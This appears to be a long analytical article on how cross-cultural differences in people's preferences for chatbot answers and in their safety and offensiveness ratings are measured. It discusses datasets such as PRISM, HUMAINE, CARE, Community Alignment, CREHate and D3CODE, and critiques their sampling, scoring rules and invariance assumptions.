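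People largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, giving them average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They were more divided on whether a model should reflect the user's own values, with ratings averaging 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

The ranking of models varied with participants' location. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, the smallest Llama 2 model fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Kirk and colleagues based the rankings on which model beat which within a conversation, so a participant's general harshness didn't affect them. The rankings still depended on how widely a participant spread their scores, because scores within five points of each other counted as ties, and someone who uses a narrow part of the slider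 will produce more ties.

These regional shifts in model rankings are weaker evidence of cultural differences than they look. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 participants, the order of the top ten models varied a lot, so a small regional sample could move a model several places by chance. Participants also chose their own topics, which differed between regions: people in the United States asked about abortion more often than people almost anywhere else. Regional labels can mislead too, since 94% of the participants from the Middle East were from Israel.

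### Testing whether each quality has the same weight

PRISM's separate ratings allow a more direct test. For each country c, an analyst could estimate

overall score = α_c + λ₁_c × factuality + λ₂_c × creativity + … + error

The analyst would then check whether forcing the weights (the λs) to be equal across countries made the predictions much worse, as in the test for metric invariance. Subtracting each person's average rating over six conversations from each of their ratings would also remove differences in how generously people rate.

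PRISM's design makes this test hard to carry out because participants rated the separate qualities only for the model they had scored highest. In the invented example, people in country A would rate only the qualities of X, and people in country B only those of Y. Leaving out the rejected answers narrows the range of scores and can distort the weights.

Asking participants how much each quality had mattered may not reliably measure the weight they gave it. Except for safety, their replies correlated strongly with how well they thought the model had done, and only weakly with what they had called important in the survey. Some people may have been praising a good answer again instead of explaining their choice.

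Most countries in PRISM also have too few participants. The British and American samples had at least 300 people each, which left no more than 900 for all other countries. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) used PRISM to train separate reward models for seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel, but *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another dataset on values, describes PRISM as too Western and its national samples as too small for country-specific training. The balance was similar in a follow-up, *PRISM-X* (2026), where nearly half of the 530 returning participants lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* also points out that the models' answers in PRISM were often too alike to give people much choice.

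### One word for several qualities

Estimating weights makes sense only if raters mean the same thing by each quality. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) reanalyzed a different part of PRISM, in which participants described in their own words how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

Most people who asked for truth just wanted the model to be factual or accurate. Among those who explained further, some wanted all sides of a question so they could decide for themselves, some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and others wanted facts that people might find offensive. An answer that gives only the expert consensus would satisfy the second of these groups but disappoint the first. People disagreed more openly about whether the model should be human-like. Of the 15% who mentioned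 this, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings.

The percentages are approximate. Two human coders agreed only moderately on which values an answer expressed (kappa of .49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The replies averaged only about 40 words, so a person who didn't mention politeness may still care about it.

These differences appeared among people all writing in English, and translation can add more. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe an earlier project, the Global AI Dialogues, in which participants broadly agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took this to mean good output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalization. A questionnaire with a single item on accessibility would have recorded the agreement and missed this difference. Open interviews can reveal such differences, and Anthropic's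 *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews in 70 languages, though only with people who already used the company's model, Claude.

The size of national differences also varies by quality. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Americans supported measures to make AI output accurate and reliable more strongly than Germans did, with a regression coefficient of 0.82. The gap was 0.65 for reducing bias and 0.26 for safety. For content that promotes a vision of society, it was −0.06 and not significant. If Americans simply agreed more readily with every question, all four gaps should have been similar. The study attributes the pattern to Americans' greater exposure to AI, but a comparison of only two countries can't separate exposure from other differences between them.

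### HUMAINE and the differences within two countries

A much larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), had enough participants to compare groups in detail, but only in the United States and the United Kingdom. Petrova and colleagues used a framework they called HUMAINE to collect judgments of 28 models from 23,404 people, recruited from 22 demographic groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within each country.

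Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked the better model or declared a tie on each of five dimensions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, fluidity and adaptiveness, trust and safety, and overall performance.

The researchers analyzed the choices with a Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, which turns wins and ties into estimates of skill. Model i's advantage over model j for a particular rater is

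η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √3

Here θ is a model's general skill on the dimension, and u is the sum of three adjustments, for the rater's age, ethnic and political group. Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as one. The probabilities of the three outcomes are

P(i wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(j wins) = e^(−η) / Z

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν, which makes them add up to 1. The parameter ν (nu) is the readiness to declare a tie. If ν is 0.22, two equally good models tie 10% of the time, and a model with an advantage of 0.5 wins 67% of its comparisons. If ν is 3.7, equal models tie 65% of the time, and the same advantage brings only 28% wins. In both cases the better model wins about 2.7 times for each loss.

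The observed tie rates were 10% for the overall winner and 65% for trust and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely give people a basis for judging safety, or that the models have become similar in safety.

Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so chance accounts for part of the average shift. Chance is a less likely explanation for Magistral's decline with age, because the decline appeared in both countries.

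Apparent differences between countries can reflect differences in age, if the samples aren't matched for it, or in how people tend to answer. Participants aged 55 and over declared a tie for overall winner 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group. The statistical model has only one tie parameter, ν, for each dimension, so it can't account for one group declaring ties more readily than another. If older people do so, their preferences will look weaker than they are. This affects the estimated strength of their preferences more than the ranking of the AI models.

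The study is large, but its participants come from two rich, English-speaking countries, so it can't show whether age matters more than culture. It also doesn't show that the five dimensions suit other countries. Four of the dimensions came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 qualities. Factor analysis reduced the qualities to a few groups, partly because the raters hardly distinguished some of them. For example, task effectiveness and reasoning had an estimated correlation of 1.006, above the possible maximum of 1, which is a sign that the analysis couldn't separate the two.

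Cultural awareness was one of the 30 qualities but has no dimension of its own in the final list. It might have had one if the pilot had taken place in Lagos or Seoul, where people may get more answers that assume an American way of life. The researchers don't report comparing the factors between Americans and Britons, so even configural invariance is an assumption. More data would at least help with small groups. HUMAINE contained 174,000 votes on 33 models by the time *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reused it, but the analysts kept only 15 models so that each group had enough comparisons.

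### How much directness is acceptable

Many qualities of style have a best level, but in a weighted average, more of a good quality always raises the score. An answer can be too blunt or too deferential, and the best level of deference may differ between countries. If it is 2 out of 5 in one country and 4 in another, raising an answer's deference from 2 to 4 makes the answer worse in the first country and better in the second. In a factor analysis, deference would then have loadings with opposite signs in the two countries.

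In *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) measured the range of reply styles that people from eight countries find acceptable. They combined six situations, such as giving criticism or talking about achievements, with eight relationships, such as boss and employee or husband and wife. For each of the 48 combinations, OpenAI's o3 wrote the start of a conversation and five replies with the same content but different styles, for example from proud to humble. Three people from each country picked the most appropriate reply. The researchers set the acceptable range at the mean choice plus or minus 0.674 standard deviations, which covers the middle half of a normal distribution.

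Expectations varied with the relationship as well as the country. Indian participants expected more gratitude at work than within the family, where people see help as a duty. Setting one level of politeness for each country would ignore this difference. The replies were all in English, though, and came from people talking to each other, so they don't show which of these relationships users have in mind when they talk to an AI.

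Havaldar and colleagues then asked five language models to pick the reply that suited each country. The models chose a reply within the acceptable range 64% of the time for both the United States and the Netherlands, but 49% of the time for India. All five did worse for India than for the United States. The researchers conclude that models adapt best to Western norms.

Havaldar and colleagues' scoring could also explain why the models appear to understand American style better. If three annotators pick replies 1, 2 and 3, the range after rounding includes all three, and a model that guesses has a 60% chance of being right. If all three pick reply 2, only that reply counts, and the chance falls to 20%. The test is therefore easier for countries whose annotators disagree. To show that the models do understand American style better, the researchers would need to compare each country's result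 with the score from guessing.

### Chinese, Arabic and Japanese preferences

English-only studies can't capture how people judge answers in their own languages. The *CARE* dataset has 3,490 questions about culture in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, on subjects such as social norms, everyday knowledge and proverbs, with about 31,700 answers from people and models. Native speakers wrote some of the questions after searching social media for experiences of culture shock, which added customs that locals rarely think to explain.

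For each question, native annotators ranked nine models' answers by cultural appropriateness and scored them. Additional annotators rated a sample of the same answers. Agreement was high in all three languages, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .84 for Chinese, .86 for Arabic and .92 for Japanese, where 1 is perfect. But only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators supplied the main ratings. They may agree with each other and still not represent the hundreds of millions of people who speak Chinese or Arabic.

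The researchers used the best and worst answers to each question to train models toward the native speakers' preferences. The average score of Google's Gemma 2 9B rose from 6.49 to 6.89 out of 10 in Chinese, from 5.33 to 5.84 in Arabic and from 5.09 to 5.28 in Japanese. Mistral 7B, which started from much lower scores, gained only 0.08 in Chinese and 0.01 in Japanese. Training on CARE worked better than training on general preference datasets 3 to 17 times as large. Because the general datasets weren't about culture, this comparison can't separate the effect of the native speakers' judgments from the effect of the subject matter.

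The gains within each language are easier to interpret than the differences between languages. Gemma's higher score in Chinese doesn't mean it serves Chinese users better than Japanese users, since the questions and annotators were different. Each score also combines everything that makes an answer appropriate into one number. To find out whether Arab and Japanese annotators weigh politeness or accuracy differently, researchers would have to ask both groups to rate those qualities separately, for rejected answers as well as preferred ones.

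## How the answers on offer limit what preference data can show

Raters can only compare the answers they are shown. If none is the kind they want, they pick the least bad one, and the dataset records it as their preference. Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues give an example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. A user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one, such as a reminder that healing takes time. If the model writes only secular replies, the ratings can't show who wanted a religious one.

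Suppose the appeal of a reply depends on its warmth *k* and its religious content *r*, with weights that differ between countries. The chance that a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2 is then

P = σ(w_k(k₁ − k₂) + w_r(r₁ − r₂))

If neither reply has religious content, r₁ − r₂ is zero and the weight w_r has no effect on the ratings. Raters in two countries could then hold opposite views about religious comfort and still give identical ratings.

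Suppose 70% of people in country A and 20% in country B would choose a religious reply if one were offered. Raters in both countries see four secular replies, and 80% in each country pick the warmest. An analyst would conclude that the countries agree, and an invariance test wouldn't detect a difference, because the replies don't vary in religious content. If a religious reply replaced one of the four, the two countries' choices would differ. A reward model trained on the original ratings would have no data on religious replies, so its scores for them would be guesswork.

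### Sixty everyday requests in five countries

The Meta study tested whether people want a wider range of answers than models give. It surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for dinner ideas or help with a deadline, and each participant saw 20 of them, chosen at random.

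Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's own models, wrote all the answers. It first gave a short default answer to each prompt. The researchers then asked it for four answers with different perspectives on a value dimension, selected three by hand, and labeled one for each pole and one as balanced. In 70% of the sets, the dimension was one of the two Inglehart-Welzel axes. The others contrasted individualism with collectivism, or traditional with progressive gender roles. Professionals translated the sets into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, leaving out a few prompts that didn't suit other countries, such as one about the SAT, an American college admission test. Half the Indian participants read them in Hindi and half in English, according to preference.

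Participants chose one of the four answers. A secular-rational or self-expression answer counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0. A person's position on each axis was the average of their scores.

In every country, people's positions clustered around the balanced midpoint, but a substantial share fell in each quadrant. The five countries also looked much alike, though they differ on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The researchers suggest that everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity hacks, were too mundane to bring out the differences. They conclude that results from social surveys can't simply carry over to chatbots.

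### What 21 models wrote

The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. They used GPT-4o to compare each model's answer with the balanced answer that participants had seen. In English, nearly all the models scored toward both secular-rational and self-expression values, and their scores matched only 41% of human scores.

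The researchers calculated the 41% by taking the lowest model score on each axis and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure is a share of people's average positions, and doesn't mean that people would reject 59% of the models' answers. Participants chose the default answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, when choosing at random would give 25%. The main analysis leaves these choices out.

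The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival answers. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, its English answer mentioned civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi answer listed free access, neutrality and saving time. The Hindi answer may reflect different values, or it may just be plainer because the model is less proficient in Hindi.

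Raters usually choose among answers that one or more models wrote independently. The researchers report that 60% to 80% of sets of four answers contained no traditional or survival answer. Their averages by value imply a slightly higher range of 70% to 85%, since only 30% of sets contained a survival answer and 15% a traditional one.

More independent answers would be an inefficient remedy. If each answer has probability *p* of being traditional, the chance of at least one in a set of *n* is

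coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Coverage of 15% with four answers implies that *p* is about 4%. Raters would then have to read 23 answers per prompt for 60% of the sets to include a traditional one, and more if some prompts rarely produce one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't reliably help either. When GPT-4o received the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, all four answers began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

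### Negatively correlated sampling

The researchers addressed this by having one model write all four answers together. This is a form of negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Suppose a quarter of all answers are traditional. If the answers are independent, 68% of sets of four will include at least one traditional answer. If traditional answers always come in fours, only 25% of sets will include any, and if they are spread evenly across sets, every set will include one.

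The procedure takes a single instruction:

1. The model receives the user's prompt and a request for four responses "that represent diverse values." The request doesn't name any values.
2. The model writes the first answer, much as it might have done anyway.
3. It writes each later answer with the earlier ones in view, so the instruction pushes it away from what it has already written.
4. A program splits the text into four answers, and the rater sees them side by side.

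GPT-4o now offered the procrastinating user a chat as a well-earned break, a talk about the task itself, a suggestion to work for just five minutes, and a remark that life isn't all about productivity. Across models, the average share of answer sets that included an answer reflecting traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share that included one reflecting survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

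To see whether wider coverage improves training, the researchers paired the opening prompts of the PRISM conversations with three different sets of answers. They used GPT-4o to simulate a rater who always prefers one value, then trained two Llama models on its choices using four methods. The table shows results for the smaller model after direct preference optimization, which makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Each figure shows how often the judge found the trained model closer to the target value than the original model, so 50% means no change.

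| Target value | Independent answers from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Negatively correlated answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Adding 20 more models had far less effect than asking one model for varied answers. Negatively correlated answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons across all values, methods and model sizes. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model toward survival values with examples in its prompt.

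GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and graded the trained models. This is acceptable for testing whether a model can learn a given rater's preferences, because even preferences based on odd ideas about tradition should be learnable. But it doesn't show that people would recognize the results as traditional or secular. Some trained models stated their outlook in their answers. When asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, one began "From a Scientific Standpoint" and called the idea a myth. A judge can easily identify such an answer as secular, but a user who prefers secular answers may not want that introduction.

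### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta used the method to collect *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The first version of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, in July 2025, reported almost 200,000 comparisons, and a second wave that autumn recruited more people from underrepresented groups. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters saw four answers to each message. For the opening message of a conversation, three were negatively correlated and one was a default answer, while for later messages all four were negatively correlated. The instructions told the model not to start answers with phrases like "From Y perspective."

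At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. In PRISM, each prompt had only one rater, so any two raters could have differed because they had asked different things. Raters also explained 44% of their choices in writing, which could help show whether people in two countries picked the same answer for the same reason.

The raters are less typical of their countries than the survey participants were. All needed some English, because the instructions and explanations were in English. In India, 82% had at least a post-secondary degree. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance it by education. Agreement between Brazil and France in these data might therefore be agreement between educated English speakers in the two countries.

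The choice of topics can narrow a dataset as much as the choice of answers. When the researchers generated shared prompts, they excluded politics, health and human rights, among other subjects. Raters could raise these subjects in other conversations, but then they were no longer responding to the same prompt. *PLURAL* argues that both PRISM and Community Alignment mostly record preferences between generic assistant answers and don't isolate the values behind them. It instead uses language models to turn people's answers to values surveys into imaginary dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. This puts the focus on values, but no person chooses between the replies, and any non-invariance in the survey carries over.

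### Do the labels measure values?

Participants in the Meta survey could have chosen an answer for reasons unrelated to its label, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, when a user asks for keyboard shortcuts, the survival answer lists three, while the self-expression answer lists none and has a question about what kind of workflow the user wants to create. When a user asks how early to get up to fit in exercise and breakfast, only the survival answer gives a time. People who just wanted the information would look survival-oriented on both prompts.

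Other answers fit their value labels only loosely. Inglehart and Welzel's survival values concern economic and physical security, but the survival answer on building muscle includes the advice to "survive and thrive in the gym." The secular-rational answer about the Normans describes them as a "historically contingent group of medieval social actors," which could put off readers of any outlook. If people in one country care more about plain or practical answers, that preference could appear in the scores as a difference in values, or hide a real one.

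The researchers report no test of measurement invariance. They ran an exploratory study with about 200 people in each country, who could describe the answer they wanted if none of those offered suited them. The two Inglehart-Welzel axes stood out in what people wrote. This is some evidence that the axes matter to users and aren't just an imported scheme. But the samples weren't representative, and the researchers who coded the replies already had four dimensions in mind.

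They also checked the judge, GPT-4o, in each language. It agreed with their labels 80% to 84% of the time on the traditional axis and 88% to 91% on the survival axis, with little difference between languages. But the labels came from the English originals, so the check shows only that GPT-4o labels the Hindi versions much as the team labeled the English ones. It doesn't show whether Hindi speakers would label them the same way.

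Random mistakes by the judge can't explain why the models cluster in one corner, because they make models look more moderate. If the judge is right 80% of the time, a model that always writes secular answers will score about 0.8 instead of 1. The scoring rule, however, makes models look more extreme. The judge had to say which side of the balanced answer a model's answer fell on, and it declared a tie only in the rare case that both verdicts were equally probable. A model that is always slightly more secular than the balanced answer would therefore score 1, while a person who always chose the balanced answer would score 0.5. Since people and models aren't on the same scale, the scores are good evidence for the direction of the models' lean but not for its size.

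The existing data would allow an invariance test. About 320 people in each country saw any given pair of prompts, which is enough to see roughly whether people who choose the traditional answer to one prompt also tend to choose it for others. If they do in France but not in India, the score doesn't measure the same thing in both countries.

### How much of the variation is real?

The Meta survey's finding of wide variation inside every country rests on very few choices per person. Each participant saw about 14 sets on the two Inglehart-Welzel axes. Excluding default answers left a typical American with five or six choices, or fewer than three per axis if the prompts divided evenly.

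Someone who picks at random among the three labeled answers, three times, has a 26% chance of averaging exactly 0.5, a 37% chance of averaging above it, and a 37% chance of averaging below it. In a country of such people, scores would cluster around the midpoint and every quadrant would contain many people. Any two such countries would look alike. With cutoffs at 0.5 on both axes, 40% of these people would fall in the models' corner, close to the study's 41%. The actual cutoffs may differ, but the comparison shows that the 41% figure alone is not enough to distinguish varied values from inconsistent choices.

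People's choices are unlikely to be pure noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) used another dataset, PluriHarms, to compare the variation in each annotator's ratings within a theme with a random baseline for that person. Most annotators were more consistent than the baseline, but consistency varied continuously, with no clear line between good and bad annotators. The paper doesn't report a similar check for the Meta survey, which would mean comparing each person's position on half the prompts with their position on the other half.

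Leaving out the default answer could also hide differences between countries. The default usually leaned secular or toward self-expression, so people with that outlook had two suitable answers, and the analysis discarded one of them. In these invented figures for 100 choices per country, the default counts as secular.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Default answer | 60 | 35 |
| Labeled secular answer | 15 | 25 |
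| Balanced answer | 10 | 15 |
| Traditional answer | 15 | 25 |
| Average without the default | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average with the default | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Neither average is clearly right. The first discards most of country A's choices, while the second gives secular answers two of the four places and depends on people having chosen the default for its values. When the researchers did include the default, people's positions shifted toward self-expression, but a significant share in every country stayed on the survival side, and positions on the traditional axis remained balanced. Excluding the default therefore didn't create the variation within countries, though it may have made the countries look more alike.

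### Whose idea of good conduct?

Survey researchers disagree about how well a country's average describes its people. Wightman and colleagues cite Fischer and Schwartz, who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues, who defend nations as strong cultural units. Their own results support part of each view. Country predicted how closely a European's opinions matched a model's about as well as 15 social characteristics together, including education, income and religion. Using both country and social characteristics gave the best predictions.

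People can vary widely within countries that still differ clearly from one another. In *PLURAL*, a simple statistical classifier trained on the survey answers of 500 people in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe identified people's countries with 89.4% accuracy, against 20% by chance. Many small differences can add up to this. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another agree with a statement, a single answer identifies the country 60% of the time. With 25 unrelated statements of this kind, going by the majority of a person's answers is right about 85% of the time, although 40% of each country still disagrees with its majority on each statement. The classifier may also have learned from response styles or quirks of translation, which identify a country just as well as values do.

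Researchers also ask different questions to find out what suits a country. Participants in the Meta survey said which answer they preferred. *PLURAL* had 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judge which answer was more typical of values in their country. Given two replies to a bereaved user, an atheist in Brazil could prefer the secular one and correctly call the religious one more typical. Training on preferences would give weight to that person's own wishes, while training on judgments of typicality would teach the model to follow the majority.

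Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another of equal size want religious comfort. A model that gives everyone the same reply will suit half of them. A model that follows each country's majority will suit 60%, but the other 40% will still get the wrong kind of comfort. Asking users whether faith matters to them could help both those who want religious comfort and those who don't, in either country.

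## Safety ratings from raters around the world

A model can adapt some answers to the user, for example by asking a grieving person whether faith matters to them, but its developer has to decide in advance what it shouldn't say to anyone. Developers base many of these decisions on safety ratings, in which people judge whether a post, image or chatbot answer is hateful, offensive or unsafe. If raters in one country call more of the same material unsafe than raters in another, the two groups may disagree about what is harmful, or the first group may use the scale more strictly.

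### The same posts in five countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, introduced CREHate, a set of 1,580 English-language posts. They took 980 from an existing, largely American collection and found the other 600 by searching YouTube and Reddit for hateful words suggested by people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five raters in each of these countries and five in the United States labeled every post as hate or not hate, and the majority in each country decided that country's label.

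The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, from 83.7% for Australia and Britain down to 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa. Pairs whose norms differed more, as measured by an index of cultural distance, tended to agree less (r = −.66). That correlation is based on only ten pairs, and each country appears in four of them. Singapore's labels differed most from the others, but its raters came from a recruitment platform not used for any other country, which may explain part of the pattern.

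Groups of raters also disagree when nationality plays no part. Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 ratings of each post, and these mixed groups agreed on about 81% of the posts. National groups agreed only about two percentage points less often. If disagreements among five mixed groups split in the same way as those among the national groups, all five would agree on about 61% of the posts, so most of the disagreement behind the 56.2% figure comes from differences between individuals. Singapore and South Africa, however, agreed with each other seven points less often than the mixed groups did, a far larger gap than chance would produce.

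Some disagreement probably comes from a lack of local knowledge. One post is a racist joke about Harlem, a historically Black neighborhood in New York. Most raters in four countries labeled it hate, but most in South Africa didn't. South African raters may object to racism just as much but not recognize the reference, in which case the post shows differential item functioning. Two of the researchers judged the likely reason for disagreement on each of 400 disputed posts. They attributed 44.3% to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjective reactions, such as personal bias on a divisive topic. They didn't ask the raters, so these are informed guesses.

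### Offensiveness in 21 countries

*D3CODE* (2024), a larger dataset by Davani, Díaz and colleagues, covers more of the world, with 4,309 raters from 21 countries grouped into eight regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 English comments from a set of 4,554 social media comments. In choosing the set, the researchers favored comments that earlier raters had disagreed about or that mentioned religion, gender or sexual orientation. At least three people from every region rated each comment.

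Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, analyzed the same ratings. They describe the scale as running from 0 (not offensive at all) to 5 (extremely offensive), but also call it a five-point scale. The average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in both Oceania and the Sinosphere (here China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly.

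These differences between regions were small compared with the differences between individual raters. Individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in the ratings, countries for 2.9% and regions for 0.7%. Agreement among raters from the same region was also low, ranging from .09 to .14 on an index where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, which mentioned profanity and hurtful words meant to insult. The regions differed somewhat less in this half. The F statistic, which compares differences between groups with variation inside them, was 15.2 with the definition and 19.0 without it. Different ideas of what "offensive" means may explain part of the regional gap, but most of it remained when everyone had the same definition.

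The way the study handled comments that participants did not understand could have affected the averages. Participants could choose "I do not understand this message," and those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. Americans and Australians are unlikely to have understood English comments less well, so people elsewhere may have been more reluctant to choose this option and guessed instead. The analysis dropped the "I do not understand" answers but kept any guesses.

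The researchers also mixed in five harmless comments and excluded anyone who rated any of them as offensive. This removed careless participants, but may also have removed people who avoid the bottom of any scale. Since everyone who remained had given these comments the same rating, the comments can't serve as anchor items for comparing how people in different regions use the scale.

### Adding cultural zones to the model

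In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for datasets that would show whether culture matters beyond age, gender and ethnicity. Of 1,062 candidate records, only eight had both demographic and geographic information about the raters. The eight included D3CODE, CREHate, the safety ratings in PRISM, DIVE (ratings of AI-generated images) and DICES-990 (ratings of chatbot conversations by Americans and Indians).

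The researchers assigned each rater to a cultural zone on the Inglehart-Welzel map according to the rater's country. They then used a multilevel model, which separates differences between raters from differences between the things they rate:

rating = β₀ + zone effect + u + v + ε

Here β₀ is the average in a reference zone, u is the rater's tendency to rate high or low, v is the item's tendency to get high or low ratings, and ε is what remains. For yes-or-no labels, the same sum gives the log odds of an "unsafe" label. Saakyan and colleagues fitted the model with and without the zone effect to test whether the effect improved the fit by more than chance would.

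Adding zones improved the model's fit in six of the eight datasets. When the model already contained age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, adding zones still improved the fit in six datasets, but with CREHate in place of DIVE. All the DIVE raters lived in Britain or the United States, so their ethnicity may have carried much of the same information as their country of birth.

Zones reduced the unexplained variance between raters by 5.1% on average, or by 4.6% after accounting for demographics. CulturalFrames, a dataset about stereotypes in AI-generated images, raises these averages considerably. Its reduction before accounting for demographics was 18.4%, compared with an average of 3.2% for the other seven datasets. Raters in each culture also judged a different set of images in CulturalFrames, so if one country's images were more stereotyped, the model could attribute some of that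 difference to the raters.

In D3CODE, zones accounted for 5.2% of the variance between raters, or about 1% of all the variation in the ratings. But the zones at the two ends were fairly far apart. Compared with raters in English-speaking countries, those in the African-Islamic zone rated comments 0.30 points higher and those in the Confucian zone 0.19 points lower. This gap of 0.49 is about three-quarters of the standard deviation between raters within a zone (0.64). If we picked one person at random from each of these two zones, the one from the African-Islamic zone would be more easily offended about 71% of the time, but a person's zone would still be a poor basis for predicting their ratings.

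### What a shift in the average can mean

The zone effect raises or lowers every rating from a zone by the same amount, like a difference in intercepts, but it can't show why the average rating differs between zones. In this invented example, raters in three zones score three posts from 0 to 5.

| | Mild insult | Joke about God | Violent threat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
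| Zone B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Zone C | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Zones B and C both have an effect of 1 relative to A. Raters in C agree with those in A about insults and threats but consider a joke about God much more offensive, which suggests a different idea of harm. Raters in B score everything one point higher. They may use the scale more strictly, or they may find everything more offensive. An analyst could detect the pattern in zone C by letting the zone effect vary from post to post. This wouldn't show which explanation is right for zone B, because both would produce the same ratings.

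Asking raters more questions about each post would let analysts check whether the answers relate to one another in the same way for different raters. D3CODE's raters answered only one question per post, which rules out this check. *Rating the Raters* uses hate-speech data that allows it, because raters answered ten survey questions about every comment.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that if groups rate differently because they have different values, it may be right to adapt a model to each group, but if they interpret the criteria differently, researchers should improve the questionnaire. Checking whether people answer consistently can't distinguish the two cases, since someone can consistently apply an unusual interpretation.

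### How many items would change sides

Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how often a less diverse group of raters would miss items that people elsewhere would consider unsafe. They divided the map into quadrants, such as secular countries with self-expression values and traditional countries with survival values. They called an item culturally sensitive if people in exactly one quadrant would consider it unsafe. Researchers who recruited nobody from that quadrant would label the item safe.

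For each quadrant, they first estimated H, the probability that most people there would call the item unsafe. Before seeing any ratings, they treated every possible share of "unsafe" votes as equally likely, and then they updated on the votes. They combined the results into a score for each quadrant:

S = H in this quadrant × (1 − H) in each of the others

An item counts as culturally sensitive if S is above 0.5 for one quadrant. In one D3CODE comment, the writer asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need to "wise up." All five raters from traditional, self-expression countries found it offensive, while none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did. H is 0.98 for the first group and 0.002 for the second, so S is about 0.98.

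An item also passes on much weaker evidence. If two quadrants have three raters each, and two raters in one quadrant vote "unsafe" while none in the other do, then S = .69 × .94, or about .64. Under this rule, between 10.9% and 13.9% of items were sensitive in the four datasets with more than a hundred usable items, and the average over all six datasets was 10.5%. The estimate that about 10% of items would be wrongly called safe comes from these figures.

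Chance could produce a good part of that figure. Suppose everyone in two quadrants has the same 30% chance of calling an item unsafe, so there is no cultural difference. The rule would still flag the item 17% of the time with three raters in each quadrant, and about 7% of the time with twelve. The researchers don't report how many items the rule would flag if they shuffled the raters among quadrants at random, which would show how much of the 10% is noise. They report that the average falls to 3.4% when S has to exceed .7, and to 0.4% when it has to exceed .9.

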